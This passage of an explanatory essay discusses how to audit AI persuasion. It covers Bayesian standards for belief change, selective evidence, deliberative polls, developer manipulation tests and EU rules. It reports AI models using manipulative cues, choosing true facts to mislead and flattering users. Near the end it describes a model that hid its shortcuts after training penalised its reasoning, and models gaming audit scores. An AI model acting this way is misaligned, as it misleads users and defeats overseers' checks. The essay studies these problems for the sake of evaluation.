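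Simulated users can also change how the assistant behaves. When Gemini was explicitly instructed to use manipulative cues, Akbulut and colleagues found them in 64.5% of its replies to a language model playing the participant, compared with 30.3% of its replies to real people. When Gemini was given only a goal, the figures were 22.3% and 8.8%. Akbulut and colleagues think the simulated participants behaved differently from real ones. The researchers could also give Gemini more aggressive instructions when no real person would read its replies.

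Moore and colleagues tried to build a better stand-in by giving it explicit beliefs. Their simulator uses a Bayesian network, a map of connected beliefs with a probability attached to each. For example, believing that short videos reduce attention spans makes it more likely that social media are making people stupid. The simulator works in three steps:

1. A language model splits the persuader's message into separate claims and identifies the beliefs that each one concerns.
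2. The network raises or lowers the probability of those beliefs, then updates the connected ones.
3. A language model writes a reply that fits the new beliefs.

GPT-5.4 rated how human each participant seemed, from 0 to 100, based on the conversation and the belief ratings. Real people scored 80, the network-based simulator 81 and an ordinary language model 65. Telling the ordinary model about the network without making it follow the updates did not help. The choice of simulator also changed which AI persuaders ranked highest, so a developer who tests on unrealistic listeners could select the wrong model.

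A score of 81 means the simulator looked human to another language model, which is an easier test than predicting how a particular person will respond. The researchers also set whether each simulated listener responds to logic, authority or emotion. Such a simulator can help a team work out what would follow if Dana were moved by evidence, but only an experiment with people can show whether she is.

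## How far should the person's belief have moved?

Suppose an experiment showed that the traffic figure from the neighbouring city changed Dana's mind. Even if the figure is true and relevant, her belief could have moved too far. One city's experience might justify going from doubtful to unsure, but not to certain. An auditor therefore needs a standard for the size and direction of a change as well as for the reasons behind it.

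### How much should one argument count?

The most precise standard comes from probability theory. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, treat a belief as a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. On their account, an argument's strength depends largely on how much likelier the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. This is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' theorem uses it to update the odds, which are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

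posterior odds (after the evidence) = prior odds (before it) × likelihood ratio

Suppose Dana thinks there is a 30% chance that a charge would cut traffic in her city. If it would, she puts the chance of a fall like the one in the neighboring city at 60%. If it wouldn't, she puts it at 20%, because traffic can drop for other reasons. The likelihood ratio is 60/20 = 3, so her odds become 30/70 × 3 ≈ 1.29, which is a probability of 1.29 / (1 + 1.29), or about 56%.

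Given the same evidence, someone who starts at 5% should move to 14%, and someone who starts at 80% should move to 92%. Those are rises of 9 and 12 points, compared with Dana's 26, although all three people gave the evidence the same weight. The number of points a belief moves therefore depends partly on where it started. For this reason, Hahn and Oaksford distinguish how convinced someone is after hearing an argument from how much the argument changed their mind.

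An auditor can also work backwards from the change in belief. Someone who goes from 30% to 90% has multiplied their odds by 21, so the auditor can ask whether the evidence was 21 times more likely if the claim was true than if it was false.

This approach helps explain why some fallacious arguments resemble good ones. Hahn and Oaksford compare "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" with the argument that a drug is safe because proper tests found no toxic effects. Both argue from a lack of evidence, but the drug argument is stronger because the tests would probably have found toxic effects if there were any.

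Suppose the assistant tells Dana that a study found no harm to local shops from a charge. How far this should move her belief depends on how likely the study was to detect real harm, which the assistant's statement leaves out. If the study had an 80% chance of detecting real harm and a 5% chance of a false alarm, its result is 95/20 = 4.75 times as likely if there was no harm as if there was. If it had only a 10% chance of detecting harm, with the same false alarm rate, the ratio is 95/90, or about 1.06, and Dana's belief should hardly move.

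*A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues, 2023) describes work that extends this treatment from fallacies to Walton's argument schemes. An auditor could use a scheme to decide which questions to ask about an argument, and a likelihood ratio to express how much the answers should change the person's belief.

### Counting the same evidence twice

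Suppose the assistant next tells Dana that a newspaper also reported the 15% fall. If she treats this as new evidence, she will multiply her odds by 3 again and reach 79%. But if the newspaper took its figure from the same council report, she has learned almost nothing new and should stay near 56%.

Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a man who doubts a story in his newspaper and buys a second copy to check it. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) adds the case of two newspapers that rely on the same wire report. Reading both gives stronger evidence than reading a second copy of one, but weaker evidence than reading two independent reports.

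*Phantom Evidence* (2026), which concerns false positives in AI-assisted science, uses a simple model of such overlap. If *n* pieces of evidence are equally informative and any two have a correlation of *r*, together they are worth this many independent pieces:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

In the most persuasive conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues tested in 2025, models made about 22 claims per conversation. If all 22 supported the same conclusion, they would be worth about 1.9 independent claims at a correlation of 0.5, or 4.2 at a correlation of 0.2. Even a thousand claims would be worth less than two independent ones at a correlation of 0.5. Real claims are not this uniform, and counting them doesn't show how much they overlap. But an assistant could overpersuade people with overlapping claims even if every claim were true and relevant.

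In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) tested whether people account for overlap between pieces of information. They paid participants for accurately estimating how many items were in an imaginary container. Four computers each produced an equally reliable estimate. In one task these were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. Some participants saw those four numbers. Others saw the 12 and its average with each of the other three numbers (10.5, 11 and 6). Anyone who averaged these messages would answer 9.88 instead of 7.75, because the 12 contributes to all of them.

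Overall, participants who saw the averages double-counted the 12, though most individuals either corrected for the overlap almost fully or hardly at all. The mistake nearly disappeared when there were only two messages. It was also rare when participants saw both versions of the problem, which drew their attention to the overlap. Most people could evidently do the arithmetic but hadn't noticed that they needed to. Enke and Zimmermann explained where every number came from, while an assistant may give Dana 20 claims with no sources, so her task is harder.

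Dana may also double-count what she already knew. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who combines their own information with an AI's as if the two were independent. If Dana's 30% already took account of an article about the neighbouring city, hearing the article's figure again from the assistant should barely move her.

### When the speaker chooses the evidence

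A set of true and independent claims can still mislead if the speaker picked them to make a case. Suppose ten cities have introduced a congestion charge. Traffic falls in about 60% of cities that adopt a charge if charges work, and in about 30% if they don't. Dana initially believes there is a 30% chance that charges work, and the assistant tells her about three cities where traffic fell. How much she should change her belief depends on how the assistant chose those three cities.

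| How the assistant chose the three cities | Likelihood ratio | Where Dana should end |
|---|---|---|
| It picked three of the ten at random | 8 | 77% |
| It looked for three successes, then stopped | 1.6 | 41% |
| It reported every success among the ten | 0.16 | 6% |

If the assistant chose the three cities at random, each success is twice as likely if charges work, so all three together are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as likely. If the assistant searched for three successes, it had a 99% chance of finding them if charges work and a 62% chance if they don't, so finding them is much weaker evidence. If it reported every success it found, Dana can infer that traffic did not fall in the other seven cities. Three successes in ten is about what she would expect if charges don't work, so the message should make her *less* confident that they do.

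A listener who ignores how the assistant chose its examples will move to 77% in all three cases. Checking each claim would not reveal the mistake. An AI restricted to accurate claims could still raise belief in conspiracy theories, so *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) distinguishes the local truth of each claim from the global truth of the conclusion. *JANUS* (2026) is a benchmark for this kind of distortion, in which a model selects and frames true facts to suit its goal.

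People often fail to allow for selection even when they know about it. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) reports an experiment in which participants estimated the average of six random numbers between 50 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them mainly numbers that agreed with their guess, and they knew it would. Someone who guessed "above" might see 110, 130, 130 and 150, which average 130. But the two missing numbers must be below 100 and would be about 70 on average, so the best estimate is 110.

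Many participants averaged only the numbers they saw, while many others corrected fully for the missing ones. Reminding participants to think about the missing numbers cut the error by about half. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) found a similar weakness in a game between people. Senders withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not suspicious enough when senders stayed silent unless they got repeated feedback.

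Warnings can also reduce belief change in conversations with AI. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments in which GPT-4.1 or Grok 4.5 argued against the political views of most of the 3,208 American participants. Some participants first read a short notice that developers or others can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. The notice cut belief change by about 48%. In the experiment with Grok, adding to the notice which side the AI would argue made no detectable difference.

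The experiments didn't measure how strong the AI's case was, so they can't show whether the warned participants changed their beliefs by the right amount. The warning may have led people to discount good evidence along with bad. Orchinik and Rand call for research on making people more discerning rather than more sceptical of everything.

Choosing information to suit the listener isn't always harmful. *Persuasion Through Selective Disclosure* presents an economic model in which it can benefit both speaker and listener. An assistant that tells a driver about parking and a cyclist about bike lanes may serve both well. To check whether the assistant left out evidence that mattered, an auditor could ask it to argue the opposite case and compare the facts in the two answers.

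### What if people disagree about the numbers?

Nobody can look up the likelihood ratio for a fall in traffic next door. Walton and other argumentation theorists object that putting numbers on premises often demands more precision than people have. Hahn and Oaksford reply that the numbers need to be only as precise as the question requires, just as nobody measures a table to a hundredth of a millimetre. People can use a few round values or a range, then check whether the answer depends on the exact figure.

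If reasonable people put Dana's likelihood ratio anywhere from 2 to 5, she should end between 46% and 68%. An auditor could not fault her for reaching 60%, but 90% would be too far even with a ratio of 5. Long conversations are harder to judge because the uncertainty multiplies. Three independent arguments, each with a ratio from 2 to 5, have a combined ratio from 8 to 125, which would justify anything from 77% to 98%. With ratings after every message, like those Moore and colleagues collected, an auditor could check one step at a time.

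Auditors could instead ask people whether a change in belief looks proportionate. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) had 45 annotators do this for language models that updated their beliefs during a conversation. The average rating for the size of the first update was 4.8, on a scale where 4 was neutral. But human judges may double-count evidence or overlook omissions, as the listener might.

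The Bayesian calculation also takes the starting belief as given. If Dana's 30% came from a false rumour, a larger move than the argument justified could bring her closer to the truth. The calculation applies to her belief that a charge would cut traffic, but not directly to her view on whether the city should introduce one, because that also depends on what she values. Two people can agree on how much traffic would fall and still disagree about whether that is worth the cost to commuters.

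### Deliberative polls as a standard

*DeliberationBench*, by Luke Hewitt, Maximilian Kroner Dale and Paul de Font-Reaulx, offers a standard for opinions about policy without deciding which policy is right. It compares how opinions change after a conversation with an AI with how they change after a deliberative poll, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss the proposals in small groups and question experts who disagree with each other, then take the survey again. If new information and discussion are the main reasons they change their minds, the average change suggests where informed reflection would lead the public.

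The benchmark uses four American polls from 2019 to 2023, with 2,460 participants in total. The polls covered 65 proposals, from a wealth tax to rules for chatbots. In the new experiment, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters of them discussed a topic from the polls, and the rest talked about travel. The models had no instructions to persuade anyone.

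For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in support in the AI conversations with that in the original poll, both on a scale from 0 to 10. Proposals that gained more support in the polls also tended to gain more in the conversations about American political issues (p = 0.02) and chatbot policy (p = 0.01), but not in those about travel. Here p is the probability of an association at least this strong arising by chance. The six models' effects on opinion did not differ significantly overall.

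On American political issues, deliberation in the polls reduced the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, but the AI conversations left it about the same. Individual opinions had also moved closer together in the polls, but they spread out slightly after people talked to an AI, though not significantly more than in the control group (p = 0.07). The researchers suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but they did not test this.

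The association is only weak evidence of whether people moved the right distance. Suppose three proposals gained 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 points in a poll, and 0.6, 1.5 and 3.0 points after conversations with an AI. The two sets of changes correlate perfectly, although the AI moved people three times as far, so an auditor would also need to compare the sizes. Even equal changes might not be justified, since the conversations lasted ten minutes on average and gave people much less information than a poll with briefings and experts.

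Deliberative polls can also be biased, because someone has to decide what goes into the briefing materials and participants may just follow their group. Polls also go out of date, which is partly why the researchers left out immigration. In their blog post about the benchmark, *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt acknowledge another assumption, that a different random sample of people would have changed their minds in roughly the same way.

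They reply that developers should use the benchmark as a warning sign, not a target. The correlation need not be perfect, because an AI might give people better information than the poll did, but a zero or negative correlation would be a reason to investigate.

The benchmark can't show whether any one person changed their mind for good reasons. If belief rose by 3 points in half of the users and fell by 3 in the other half, the average change would be zero. Even if Dana's belief moved exactly as far as the average poll participant's, it might have moved because of the compliment. Kroner Dale and colleagues accept that models could move people in the right direction through faulty or one-sided arguments, and recommend running other tests alongside theirs.

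### Did beliefs become more accurate?

For claims with a known answer, an auditor can check whether people ended up closer to the truth. One common measure is the squared difference between the person's belief and the answer, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. Dana's move from 30% to 56% reduces her error from 0.49 to 0.19 if a charge would cut traffic, but raises it from 0.09 to 0.31 if it wouldn't.

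One result is therefore a poor guide to whether a change was reasonable, because good evidence sometimes favors the wrong conclusion. An average over many claims is more useful. If Dana judged many claims that each had a 56% chance of being true given the evidence, her average squared error would be 0.315 if she stayed at 30%, 0.246 if she moved to 56%, and 0.300 if she double-counted the evidence and moved to 79%. Double-counting would cancel more than three-quarters of the benefit of hearing the evidence.

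*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied how people respond to an assistant's track record, using questions with known answers. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI. In the first four conversations, the AI argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it could argue for the correct answer or a wrong one.

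Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation adjusted well to the AI's accuracy. In the final conversation, a previously accurate AI persuaded them 67% of the time and a previously inaccurate one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the inaccurate AI persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the accurate one. Arguing for the truth gave the AI an advantage only when people were already very confident in their own answer.

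People may do better on familiar subjects, since the researchers chose questions that people often get wrong and participants were not supposed to look anything up. But everyday conversations often lack feedback too. Dana might wait years to see whether traffic fell after a charge was introduced, and even then she wouldn't know what would have happened without it.

### Does the change last, and survive the other side?

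Researchers can also check whether a change persists. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it either favourably or in a balanced way. Participants who got the favourable version ended up 0.168 standard deviations more positive. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101, about 60% of the original.

A lasting change is unlikely to come only from a wish to please the researchers, but it may still be unjustified. People can hold a false belief for years. They can also drop a well-supported one because they forgot the evidence or learned something that counted against it. A lasting change also doesn't mean that someone has become better at judging evidence. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025) distinguishes between changing beliefs and improving judgment,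 and its title summarizes the result.

Another test is to let people hear the other side. Suppose Dana has moved from 30% to 56%, and someone tells her about the neighbouring city's new tram line. The tram could explain much of the fall in traffic, so the likelihood ratio for the fall drops from 3 to 1.5, and Dana should lower her belief to 39%. If she had heard about the tram first, her belief about the charge would have stayed at 30%, and the fall in traffic would then have raised it to the same 39%.

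Researchers could randomise the order in which people hear the two sides. If people are responding only to the evidence, both groups should end up with about the same level of confidence. If they stay closer to whichever side they heard first, they are also responding to the order. A belief can pass this test and still change, since someone who learns of good evidence against it ought to become less confident.

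The conspiracy experiments included only part of this design, because participants always heard the correction after the case for the theory.

Outside an experiment, people may never hear the other side. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open how often conversations with AI replace other attempts at persuasion and how often they replace nothing. Dana may learn about the tram from the local paper and correct her mistake, but if the assistant is her only source, she will probably stay at 56%.

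## What do current tests of AI persuasion check, and what would a fuller audit add?

Users like Dana rarely hear the other side right after a conversation, so it would help to catch a model's poor arguments before people use it. Google has published detailed tests for manipulation that count tactics and measure changes in belief, but they don't check whether the model's reasons were good.

### What Google tests before a release

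In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its plan for managing severe risks from its models. In the April 2026 version of that plan, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the critical level for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings and could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm beyond what would occur without generative AI. Google calls this level exploratory. The 2026 version also introduced lower levels for significant but less than severe harm in some areas, such as chemical and biological weapons, but not for manipulation.

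This standard concerns outcomes. A model that lied in every conversation would stay below it if nobody believed the lies.

The tests behind the standard also cover tactics. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes one test in which a chatbot played a user with a decision to make, and software counted the manipulative cues in Gemini's replies. In some runs, Gemini only had to help the user decide. In others, it had to argue for an assigned position and could choose from a list of manipulative tactics.

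For the other test, Google recruited 610 people. Some talked to a model given those persuasive instructions, and the rest read flashcards with common arguments. Google compared how far each group's opinions moved and how willing each group was to sign a petition or donate to a cause.

Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when its only task was to help. But it was not significantly better at changing beliefs and behaviour, although both models did better than the flashcards on most measures. Google relied mainly on the test of belief and behaviour change when it concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level. The rise in manipulative cues may matter more to someone like Dana, who just wants help with a decision.

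Google still tests for manipulation, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes more than a dozen pages to it, including a section on testing by outside groups. xAI has added similar checks. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation alongside weapons and cyberattacks.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

Akbulut and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also refer to manipulation or related ideas in their public documents. Some of these documents set rules for how a model should persuade, and such rules are closer to what an audit would check than a limit on belief change is.

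The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, instructed the assistant not to steer users towards an agenda of its own, including by hiding relevant facts or emphasising them selectively. Anthropic's constitution, in the version published in January 2026, allows Claude to influence beliefs by legitimate means such as sharing evidence and giving well-reasoned arguments. Claude may appeal to emotion only where the appeal is accurate and relevant.

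OpenAI's rule mostly covers tactics and omissions, and Anthropic's also covers reasons. Under either rule, the assistant should have told Dana about the tram line if it knew about it. But these rules describe what the companies want, and a reader can't tell from them how often a model complies. An auditor could check a model's replies against its own developer's rules.

### How the European Union defines manipulation

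Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability. The ban applies only if the system distorts people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

Akbulut and colleagues describe this as defining manipulation primarily through harmful outcomes. The article does include a condition about process, since a banned technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision. However, impairing someone's judgement doesn't break the rule unless significant harm is likely to follow.

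If the assistant made up the 15% to win Dana over, the ban would probably not apply, because her higher rating for a congestion charge would hardly count as significant harm. The ban might apply if an assistant used an invented figure to talk her into handing over her savings, even though the two arguments could be equally bad.

The emphasis on harm makes sense because a legal ban on every misleading argument would cover much of ordinary advertising and politics, and regulators would have to judge the quality of millions of conversations. But the definition works poorly when the harm to each person is small. Akbulut and colleagues point out that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society, for example if an assistant pushes many voters slightly in one direction.

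To enforce the ban on manipulative techniques, a regulator would also have to show that the technique caused people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. A transcript can't establish this, for the same reason it can't show what changed Dana's mind. Researchers also can't ethically cause significant harm to measure it, so Akbulut and colleagues used small stand-ins, such as a bonus payment participants could lose.

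The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they are meeting their duties under the AI Act. It lists harmful manipulation among the large-scale risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. It focuses mainly on manipulation that distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. Like Google's critical level, it doesn't require anyone to check whether a particular user heard good reasons.

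### Judging the process or the outcome

One practical argument for judging the process is that a developer can observe a model's replies before release, but not what will happen to millions of users afterwards. There is also a moral argument, which Akbulut and colleagues accept, that trying to bypass someone's reasoning is wrong even if the attempt fails. And on a question like congestion charging, where reasonable people disagree, an auditor can judge how the assistant argued without deciding which side is right.

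One argument for judging outcomes is that process measures are weak. In the DeepMind experiments, counts of manipulative cues did not consistently predict belief change, which limits their use as an early warning for developers. Human coders also disagreed about many of the labels. A model can mislead people without using any recognised cue, by presenting true facts selectively. An outcome test can detect the resulting change in belief even if nobody has named the tactic.

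An outcome test doesn't show whether the change was for the better. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy because people may have responded to legitimate persuasion. A model that gave excellent evidence for a vaccine might change opinions a lot and look dangerous on this measure, while one that used guilt clumsily would look safe.

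Developers therefore need to test both the process, to see whether the assistant treated the user fairly, and the outcome, to see how urgent the problem is. With Gemini 3 Pro, for example, a developer looking only at belief change would have missed the rise in manipulative cues. Even together, the two tests don't measure the quality of the assistant's reasons. A polite reply that relies on a weak comparison with another city could mislead the user without any appeal to guilt or false urgency.

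### Which arguments does an ordinary answer include?

Most tests of persuasion give the model a side to argue for. Dana is more likely to ask an assistant whether her city should charge drivers, when nobody has told the assistant which side to argue for. Its answer may still favour one side through the arguments it includes and how much space it gives them.

In November 2026, *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan) measured which arguments models include when they answer contested questions. It used 28 questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment, and an existing list of 243 key points for and against that a professional debater had written. Eight models answered each question five times at each of six lengths, from 50 words to no limit. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged whether each answer asserted a key point, raised it only to dismiss it,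 or left it out.

Even with a limit of 1,000 words, no model asserted more than 58.4% of the key points on average. Short answers have to leave some points out, but all eight models gave more space to libertarian than to authoritarian arguments on social questions, and more to left-wing than to right-wing arguments on economic ones. When an answer to a social question opened with an authoritarian argument, the model dismissed that argument 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.0% for libertarian openings.

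Suppose an assistant's answer to Dana spends 90 words on three arguments for the charge and 30 words on one argument against it, which it raises only to reject. The answer is 75% in favour by word count, and 100% in favour if we count only the arguments it asserts. If the full list has four arguments on each side, the answer asserts three of the eight. A simple check for whether both sides appear would miss both the imbalance and the omissions.

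Two annotators agreed well on these labels, with a kappa of 0.85 on whether an answer included a key point and 0.80 on whether each sentence made an argument, took a position or just organised the text. The judge model agreed with them about as closely as they agreed with each other. Both kappas are far higher than the 0.39 for argument schemes in *Question Time*, probably because the task is easier. The annotators had a list to match against and didn't have to decide what kind of inference the speaker was making or how strong it was.

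Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan say they measured emphasis, not soundness. If most of the evidence favours one side, an answer that gives both sides equal space may mislead. Their results also depend on which points the debater put on the list, and they did not test whether the imbalance changed readers' minds. In an audit, the method is best suited to finding arguments the assistant left out. Someone who knows the subject then has to decide which of them mattered.

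### What happens when the user disagrees?

In a conversation, users can also object. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, studied how 14 models respond to objections. The models answered questions on seven subjects, including health, law and politics. The researchers then challenged each answer with a prepared reply, ranging from mild doubt to "That's completely false", and collected 32,340 responses.

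The researchers coded separately whether the model kept its claim, whose authority it relied on, how it treated the user socially, and what support it gave. This mattered because politeness was a poor guide to substance. Models validated the user in 85% of responses but kept their original claim in 65%. Among the third of responses that included an apology, 59% still kept the claim.

If Dana told the assistant that its 15% was baseless, it might apologise, call her scepticism healthy and repeat the figure. She could come away thinking it had reconsidered. However, in the part of the study that used factual questions, about 96% of the models' first answers were correct, so the models were usually right to keep them.

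The support that models offered is more relevant to an audit of reasons. After a challenge, 56% of responses gave some reasoning and only 12% named a source. When a user questioned the evidence for a piece of advice, models were 9.4 percentage points more likely than usual to keep their recommendation. Holding firm would be justified if the evidence exists, but the coding can't confirm that it does. The coder marks a response as "evidence" if it names a source, without checking what the source says.

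Two people coded a sample of 100 responses. They agreed closely on whether the assistant apologized (kappa of 0.91) but much less on the type of support it gave (0.52), and their kappa averaged 0.58 across the four main categories. The judge model's average agreement with one of these people, on a larger sample, was 0.67. The low agreement on support matters because an auditor most needs to know whether the assistant gave a reason.

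### Putting an audit together

An auditor could combine these methods with ways of judging arguments and measuring belief. The table lists the steps in order, with the three-sentence message to Dana about economists, the neighbouring city's traffic and cleaner air as the example.

| Step | What the auditor would do with Dana's message | How far researchers have tried it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sample conversations | Draw chats about congestion charges at random, whether or not anyone's opinion moved | Researchers have coded chats from experiments. Auditing the arguments in a random sample of everyday chats is a proposal. |
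| 2. Extract the reasons | Separate the four reasons and restore the premise that the two cities are alike | Tried on debates and tweets, with modest agreement. Largely a proposal for assistants' replies. |
| 3. Check the facts | Look up the traffic count and find out which economists the assistant meant | Tried on hundreds of thousands of claims |
| 4. Put critical questions | Ask what else changed in the neighbouring city that year | Tried on debate passages. A proposal for conversations with users. |
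| 5. Look for omissions | Compare the message with an independent list of points for and against | Tried on ordinary answers, but without measuring belief |
| 6. Measure belief | Collect ratings before and after, with a control group | Routine in experiments |
| 7. Remove or replace reasons at random | Show some people the message without the traffic figure, and others an irrelevant figure in its place | Tried by removing all the evidence at once. Replacing single reasons is a proposal. |

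Researchers do not appear to have carried out all seven steps on the same conversations. Auditors can complete the first five steps with saved transcripts. The last two need new participants, who would read messages from the sample, because everyday users don't rate their beliefs before they start chatting.

The team would need to keep a record of each judgement so that others could check it. *TRACE* proposes a format for this, though it is designed for AI agents and its developers have not yet tested it in use. Each record lists the claim, the kind of reasoning it needs, the evidence offered, the tests applied, anything missing and the verdict. Corrections are added without deleting earlier entries. The scores measure only how well the reasoning meets a stated set of rules, and *TRACE* rejects the idea of a single objective score for reasoning. An audit should publish its rules along with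 its results to make clear that the results depend on those rules.

The first five steps might produce four findings about Dana's message. The council's traffic count confirms the 15%. Nobody can check the claim about economists, because the assistant didn't name them. A tram line opened in the same month as the charge, which weakens the comparison between the cities. The message also ignores the cost to commuters, which Dana had raised.

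### Replacing one reason at a time

The auditor still has to find out whether the traffic figure changed anyone's mind, and why. Suppose 1,200 people who resemble Dana are divided at random into three groups. One group reads the original message. Another reads it without the sentence about traffic. For the rest, the auditor replaces that sentence with a true but irrelevant one of about the same length, such as that the neighbouring city's libraries lent 15% more books in the year after its charge began. These are invented results:

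| Version of the message | Average rise in support |
|---|---|
| Original | 10 points |
| Traffic sentence removed | 6 points |
| Replaced with the library figure | 9 points |

On these averages, the traffic sentence adds 4 points, and the library figure, which gives no reason to support the charge, adds 3. So most of the traffic sentence's effect seems to come from having a statistic in the message, and only 1 point from what the statistic is about.

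If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% interval for a difference between two groups of 400 is about 2.8 points either way. The effect of removing the sentence is then between 1.2 and 6.8 points, so it is probably real. The effect of relevance is between −1.8 and 3.8 points, which is consistent both with people ignoring relevance and with relevance accounting for most of the sentence's effect. The auditor should therefore report that the experiment doesn't show whether relevance matters.

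It is simplest to test a fixed message, because in a live conversation the assistant might bring up the traffic figure again two messages later. Even in a fixed message, some readers may notice that the library figure is out of place and trust the whole message less. The reasons may also back each other up, so that removing any one changes little. To test for this, the auditor could include or leave out each of the three sentences at random, which gives eight versions. Every participant would then help to estimate the effect of every sentence.

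### Reporting disagreement between coders

The findings about the message need a margin of error too. Suppose two coders check 200 conversations for serious omissions. Coder A flags 60 conversations and coder B flags 80, including 50 that both flag. Their kappa is about 0.57.

Reporting both coders' figures would be better than reporting only their average of 35%. Coder A found a serious omission in 30% of conversations, with a sampling interval of roughly 24% to 36%, and coder B found one in 40%, with an interval of 33% to 47%. The report would also state that both coders found an omission in 25% of conversations and at least one did in 45%.

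With 20,000 conversations, each coder's sampling interval would shrink to less than a point either way, but the 10-point gap between the coders would remain. A large automated audit can therefore look far more precise than it is. If the software was trained on coder A's labels, it may repeat A's judgments across thousands of conversations, and the results would not show that coder B disagreed.

When coders disagree about a single message, the auditor should also report the split and each coder's explanation. For example, two of three coders may think that one city's experience is too little evidence for a claim about another city, while the third thinks it is enough. The third coder may know that the two cities are unusually similar.

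### Cost and privacy

Careful coding is slow. If a conversation contains five replies and each takes 15 minutes to analyse, three coders who each analyse the same 200 conversations would need 750 hours in total. Experiments on single reasons need many participants. The auditor would need about 6,300 people for each version of the message to have an 80% chance of detecting the 1-point effect of relevance in the example.

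Applying every check to every conversation would be impractical. Software could check the facts and flag possible omissions in all the conversations, while people coded a random sample and measured how often the software was wrong. The auditor could reserve experiments for arguments that an assistant uses often, since a weak comparison deserves more attention when it reaches more users.

Privacy limits what auditors can collect. Dana's chat may reveal where she works, how she travels and how she votes, and other users discuss illness or debt. Asking people to donate their conversations solves the consent problem, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse. Hiding Dana's messages from the coders would protect her, but then they couldn't tell that the assistant had ignored her objection about the cost for commuters. Removing names and places before anyone reads the text is a reasonable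 compromise. The team would also have to do this before fact-checking, because a tool that searches the web may send parts of the conversation to another company.

### What if developers train models on the audit score?

If developers rewarded a model for a high audit score, it might learn to argue better, but it might also learn just to look reasonable. Dana's message contains answers to four of the 16 critical questions about its argument. The assistant could answer the five open questions about expert opinion by naming the economists, quoting them, noting their qualifications and adding that other experts agree. The message's score would rise from 4/16 to 9/16, even though the assistant would still have said nothing about the tram or the cost to commuters.

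Other measures are open to the same problem. A model could mention a weak objection to seem balanced, or replace a checkable false claim with a vague hint that no fact-checker would flag. It could also replace the listed manipulative cues with unlisted ones.

Google saw something comparable when a training run accidentally penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning about taking shortcuts (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). The model kept taking shortcuts but mentioned them less often, which made them harder to detect. This case concerned the model's private reasoning, not its arguments to users, so it is more a warning about the method than evidence about persuasion.

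The safest course is to keep at least part of the audit out of training. A developer could train on accuracy, for example, and use the search for omissions and the human coding only to check the result. Auditors could also change the questions and the list of counterarguments regularly, and have coders who know the subject look for faults that the scoring rules don't cover. If the score goes up after training but these coders find as many serious omissions as before, the model has probably learned to satisfy the scoring rules.

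Replacing reasons at random would be a useful but incomplete check. A model that had learned to add impressive but irrelevant facts to its arguments might do well on a checklist, and the experiment could show that those facts persuaded people no better than the library figure. But if readers respond to any statistic, even an assistant with excellent evidence would get the same result, so the auditor would still have to judge the evidence itself.
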